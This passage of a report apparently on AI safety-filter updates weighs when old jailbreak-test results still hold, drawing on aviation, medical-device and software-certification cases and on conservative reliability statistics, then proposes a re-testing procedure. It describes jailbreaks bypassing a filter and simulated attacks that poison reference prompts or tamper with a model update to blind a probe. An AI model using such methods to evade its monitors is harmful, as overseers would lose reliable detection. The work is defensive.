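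Such a law would still need a rule for changes that strengthen a safeguard against some attacks and weaken it against others. The overnight retraining may block the reported jailbreak but reopen several older attacks. If the law classified changes by the developer's purpose, the update would count as a fix. Test results would be a better basis. A developer that found reopened attacks would then have to close them, or keep the old classifier running alongside the new one, before it could use the faster route.

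## Deciding which changes need a new evaluation

AI laws and company policies mostly leave developers to decide how much to rely on an old test result after an update. The cases described so far suggest how they could decide. The table shows what changed in each case, which evidence people kept and which they renewed, who decided, and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Change | Evidence kept | Evidence renewed | Who decided | What followed |
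|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Smaller classifiers | Public challenge, as partial support | Stored attacks, automated prompts, some red-teaming | Anthropic | New version blocked 98.3% of stored attacks |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | Retrained cybersecurity filter | June results, the only published figures for most attacks | Reported attack, outside assessment | Anthropic | Filter blocks over 99% of that attack but raises more false alarms |
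| Sangfor | Six rounds of retraining | Everything outside its list of known threats | New threat and earlier known threats | An automatic rule | Known threats stayed covered, but one round reopened at least 47 other attacks |
| Probe experiments | New underlying model | Probe and threshold | Both error rates | Researchers | False-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% in the worst case |
| Common Criteria maintenance | Minor product change | The certificate | Developer's regression tests | Certification body | New version joins the old certificate and keeps its expiry date |
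| FIPS 140-3 urgent patch | Fix for a published flaw | Results for unaffected requirements | Affected requirements, some regression tests | NIST and its Canadian partner | Flawed version can stay validated while the fix waits |
| FDA change plan | Planned retraining | Original authorisation | Tests named in the plan | FDA in advance, then the manufacturer | Manufacturer holds back versions that miss a limit |
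| FDA 510(k) | New device | Acceptance of an older device | Comparison with that device | FDA | Long chains of comparison |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS extended to low speeds | Safety assessment of the earlier MCAS | No new safety analysis of the software | Boeing | MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people |
| CrowdStrike | New patterns for existing code | Tests of the template and earlier patterns | A flawed validator check | CrowdStrike | Millions of computers crashed |

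Under the government schemes, an outside body reviews the case for relying on old evidence. Boeing, CrowdStrike and the AI developers largely decided this themselves. Outside review can still fail, because it depends on what the developer reports. The FAA certified the 737 MAX, but the certification plans it received did not describe the low-speed extension.

The cases also differ in the risk of waiting for an update to be tested. A medical device manufacturer can usually keep the current version in service safely, but a US agency that waits for a validated patch may be running software that attackers know how to break. Delaying a safety filter update carries the same risk as the agency's delay, so the medical rule would work poorly for urgent fixes.

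These cases can't show how often relying on an old result goes wrong. The two accidents are well known because they did so much harm, and nobody counts the updates for which old test results stayed accurate.

### The argument for inheriting a result

A developer who quotes an old result for a new version relies on an argument like this:

1. The earlier result was sound.
2. The change left alone everything the result depended on.
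3. People use and attack the product as they did before.
4. So the result holds for the new version.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a developer is 95% sure of each, it may be only 85% sure that all of them are true.

An earlier result can be wrong even before the system is changed. Boeing's assessment of the original MCAS assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. Boeing would have carried this mistake forward even if extending MCAS to low speeds had not affected the assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong an assessment can be, even after a thorough and costly process.

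For a filter, the equivalent might be a test set in which someone labelled hundreds of harmful prompts as benign. Comparing the old and new versions would not reveal the mistake, because both are scored against the same wrong labels. So a developer should recheck some of the original evidence from time to time, even if each update is small.

The assumption that a change left everything relevant to an earlier result alone is least safe when a developer replaces the model whose activations a probe reads. The probe looks unchanged, but its earlier false-positive rate also depended on the model. It helps to list what a result depends on when recording it, before anyone has a reason to leave something out. For a filter, the list would include the threshold, the text or activations it receives, the policy, and the software that acts on its outputs.

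The premise about use and attacks is hardest to defend in the case of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon got past its filter within days, despite the bounty testing before launch. Even if the bypass was minor, as Anthropic maintains, different people had tried a new approach, and the earlier testing poorly predicted what they would find.

An update can also change the attacks by itself, because people whose jailbreak has just stopped working will look for another.

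The argument for relying on earlier results does hold against attackers when a change can only make the filter block more, such as lowering the threshold or running a second filter alongside the first. The developer then doesn't have to predict which attacks people will try, though it still has to measure false alarms and check that nothing else in the product changed.

### Replacing a system with one that seems better

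Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have worked out some of the mathematics of applying earlier test results to a changed system. Protection systems shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The main measure of their reliability is the probability that they fail when needed, which is similar to a filter's miss rate.

The safety standard IEC 61508 allows a record of past use as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think it is reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes can reduce reliability drastically but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how much less weight to give it.

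Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, propose a cautious way to calculate this. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a full probability distribution for the reliability of both systems, which few assessors could justify. In one version of their method, an assessor makes only two judgements:

- how likely it is that the old system's failure probability is below some limit
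- how likely it is that the new system is no worse than the old one

The method then considers every distribution that fits these judgements and uses the one with the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both judgements are correct with a probability of at least 89%, and the new system's failure probability is then at most 0.001. In the other 11% of cases, the system might fail every time. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is therefore:

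0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

If the new system then passes ten tests without a failure, the figure falls to about 0.005, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.00104. Even ten tests help a lot because a system that fails nearly every time would not pass them.

This is a good argument for testing every update at least briefly. If a developer is 90% sure that an update did no harm but runs no tests, the remaining doubt accounts for nearly all of the 0.111, even though the developer may consider the update low-risk.

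Further tests can't bring the worst case below 0.001, because the two judgements allow for an old system that is exactly that reliable and a new one that is no better. The limit disappears if the assessor can also claim some chance that the old system has no faults. That claim may be plausible for some protection systems, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network that judges whether text is harmful.

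Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the worst case after 10,000 tests without a failure is about 0.00014, but this method gives about 0.00008. Using it means counting the successful tests as evidence that the new system may be unusually good, while a cautious assessor would count them only as evidence that it isn't unusually bad.

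The calculation assumes that the two systems do the same job in the same environment, and that each demand has the same, independent chance of causing a failure. It also assumes that tests resemble real use and that testers recognise failures.

Researchers have since relaxed or extended parts of this theory. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't need to assume independence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep working without a failure. Assessing a filter would require a version of this calculation that allows for some failures, because a filter with a 1% miss rate has almost no chance of catching 1,000 harmful prompts in a row. Salako,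 Strigini and Zhao cite work that allows for failures.

### Why an attacker breaks the model

Attackers violate the assumption that tests resemble real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows that the assumption matters a great deal even without attackers. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, divided among five kinds of demand in proportion to how often each is expected to occur. This gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.001.

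The rarest kind of demand makes up 0.2% of expected use, so it gets only six tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2% of real use, the bound rises to 0.040, even though the system and its test results haven't changed. Another 300 tests of that kind would bring the bound back to about 0.001. Filter developers could similarly run enough tests of each known type of attack, even those that are rare in ordinary traffic.

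An attacker can send only the rarest kind of demand. By the same calculation, six tests without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 39% on that kind. If nobody has tested a type of attack, the results set no upper limit on how often the filter fails against it. Attackers can also reuse a prompt that works, so the average failure probability no longer predicts how often the filter will fail. Bishop and Povyakalo's example is about changes in ordinary use, so applying it to attackers is an inference.

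Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also covers an unchanged system in a new environment, as long as the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Engineers assumed this when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, and they were wrong. For a filter, the assumption is likely to be wrong from the start, because attackers who study the filter make its environment more demanding. The theory is much better suited to false positives and to harmful requests from people who don't adapt to the filter.

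A related result helps developers who replace only one filter in a system of several. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) calculate a bound for a whole system from tests of its components. The bound depends on the least-tested set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail.

Suppose a product blocks a request only if a quick first filter and a slower second filter both flag it, so a miss by either one lets the request through. If the second filter has passed 3,000 tests without a miss but a newly replaced first filter has passed only 100, the 95% bound for the pair is about 3%. If either filter could block the request by itself, both would have to miss it, so all 3,100 tests would count and the bound would be about 0.1%. As before, these bounds apply to ordinary inputs, not to a determined attacker.

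### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI need attention throughout a system's life. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also treats a safety case as an ongoing process. Its reasons for reopening a safety case include new jailbreaks and changes outside the AI system, such as another step in a harmful plan becoming easier.

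The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how a company might use a safety case after someone posts a jailbreak on social media. The safety case may already cover that possibility, so the response team can consult it when deciding whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links each claim to the state of the system and partly automates revisions. The paper builds on this work with reusable templates that include triggers for an update. Its review of 112 studies found recurring weaknesses, such as arguments that compare two systems without an explicit threshold for acceptability.

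Linking claims to the system's state would be especially useful for filters. A developer could link "400 hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak" to version 1.0 of the filter, its threshold and its underlying model. A change to any of these would automatically reopen the claim. Software should not restore the claim just because the new version passes the old tests, or a company could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake of relying on tests that never covered the new conditions.

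### A procedure for filter updates

The cases and the theory support a seven-step procedure. Some steps come directly from existing rules or research, and others are inferences from comparing them.

1. List every change since the last full evaluation, including changes to the underlying model, the policy, the input limits and the surrounding software. Common Criteria already requires such a list. The review of the 737 MAX adds unchanged parts that now have a new job. Naming the underlying model is an inference from the probe experiments.
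2. Run the old and new versions on the same harmful prompts, benign prompts and stored attacks. This comes from the research on negative flips. Having someone review every reopened attack is an inference.
3. Measure both error rates at the threshold in use. Shire and Kim recommend this for probes after every model update. Extending it to other filters is an inference.
4. Red-team the differences. This is an inference, although the smart card rules also allow targeted tests after some changes.
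5. Compare the new version with the last fully evaluated one as well as the previous one. The FDA recommends both comparisons for medical AI, and Japan's Common Criteria scheme requires developers to consider the total change.
6. Give the red-teaming result an expiry date, counted from the last search. Common Criteria and NIST both set expiry dates, but a period short enough for a filter is an inference.
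7. Release urgent patches provisionally, with a deadline for full testing. NIST's interim certificates and the European code's late reports are precedents for parts of this. Applying them to filters is an inference.

The developer can then decide about each old result separately. If no change could have affected the result, it carries over with its original date. Otherwise, if the test is automatic, the developer reruns it. If the result came from a long search by people, it doesn't count until people repeat the search, unless the change could only have made the filter block more.

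In the fourth step, red-teamers would start from the prompts on which the versions disagree and from those that scored just above the threshold. For instance, if most of the new misses are in long conversations, they would spend their first hours there. This makes a short search more productive, but it doesn't replace a full search because it can't find a regression in an area where the developer has no test prompts.

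Developers also have to protect the stored prompts. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who replaced 1% of 1,000 benign reference prompts with high-scoring harmful ones. When they reset the threshold using this set, the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also simulated an attacker who controlled the model update. In three of five runs, this attacker reduced detection in one category of harm without setting off the checks on AUROC or benign scores. A test with labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed the drop. Developers should keep such prompts for each category and limit who can edit them.

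None of the existing schemes offers a good expiry period to copy. Three months might be a sensible starting point for a filter that faces frequent attacks, ending sooner if someone publishes an important new attack technique. CCDB lets certification bodies consider the time since certification even when a change is minor, and a developer could likewise shorten the period as its evidence ages.

For provisional releases, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a limited rollout that expands as evidence of safe operation builds up. This suits systems whose failures are visible, but a filter's misses usually go unnoticed.

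For an urgent filter patch, running the old and new versions together is usually better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao describe a similar arrangement, in which engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The combined system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so an assessor can be very confident that it is no worse. They allow some doubt because adding a safety component occasionally introduces a fault.

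### The five events

Version 1.0 of the hypothetical filter had a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 400 hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak. The procedure gives these results for the five events:

| Event | Results that carry over | Results that lapse | Least testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code rewritten for speed | All, if the scores match | None, if the scores match | Stored prompts and attacks, run through the whole product |
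| 2. Threshold raised | AUROC and the score of each prompt | Both error rates and the red-teaming result | A recount, then a short search among prompts that newly pass |
| 3. Filter retrained | Policy and prompt labels | Both error rates and the red-teaming result | Automated tests before release, full red-teaming by a deadline |
| 4. Underlying model replaced | Both error rates, if the filter receives the same text | The red-teaming result | Prompts that passed the filter, then a short search on the new model |
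| 5. New attack published | Both error rates, for the kinds of prompts tested | The red-teaming result, as evidence about current attackers | The published attack and variations on it |

After the code rewrite, the developer needs to run the 1,000 prompts again, but they may not be enough. The test should also include very long inputs and unusual characters, since a faster program might handle these differently. It should compare scores as well as verdicts. If a prompt's score falls from 0.93 to 0.71, the filter still blocks it, but something has gone wrong. If the weights are identical and the scores match on a wide range of inputs, attackers face the same filter as before, so the 400 hours still count.

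Raising the threshold takes the least computation, because the developer already has the scores. Suppose the developer raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, and 15 of the 990 prompts that the filter used to catch scored between those values. The filter now misses 25 of the 1,000 prompts, or 2.5%. Some attacks that the red-teamers abandoned may also work now. The developer should run the stored attempts that the filter no longer blocks on the model and have red-teamers try to improve them.

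The earlier 990 catches can't be counted as results for the retrained filter. Before release, the developer has to rerun the harmful prompts, the benign prompts and the stored attacks, and try new variations on the reported attack. This could all be done in a day. Version 1.0 could then run alongside the new version until red-teamers have repeated the 400 hours of testing, as long as the combined false-positive rate is acceptable.

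When the company replaces the underlying model, the filter's error rates still apply only because this filter reads users' text. The developer should confirm that the product still passes the same text to the filter. Red-teamers should start their search on the new model with prompts that got past the filter but that the old model refused or answered badly. They should also spend some time on anything the new model can do that the old one couldn't, such as reading images.

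When someone publishes a new attack, the developer should test it and variations of it on the whole product the same day. If none of them works, the developer can keep the 400-hour result with its original date and add a note about the new test. If the attack is a universal jailbreak, the developer can no longer claim that none is known, and the retrained filter needs the same tests as in event 3.
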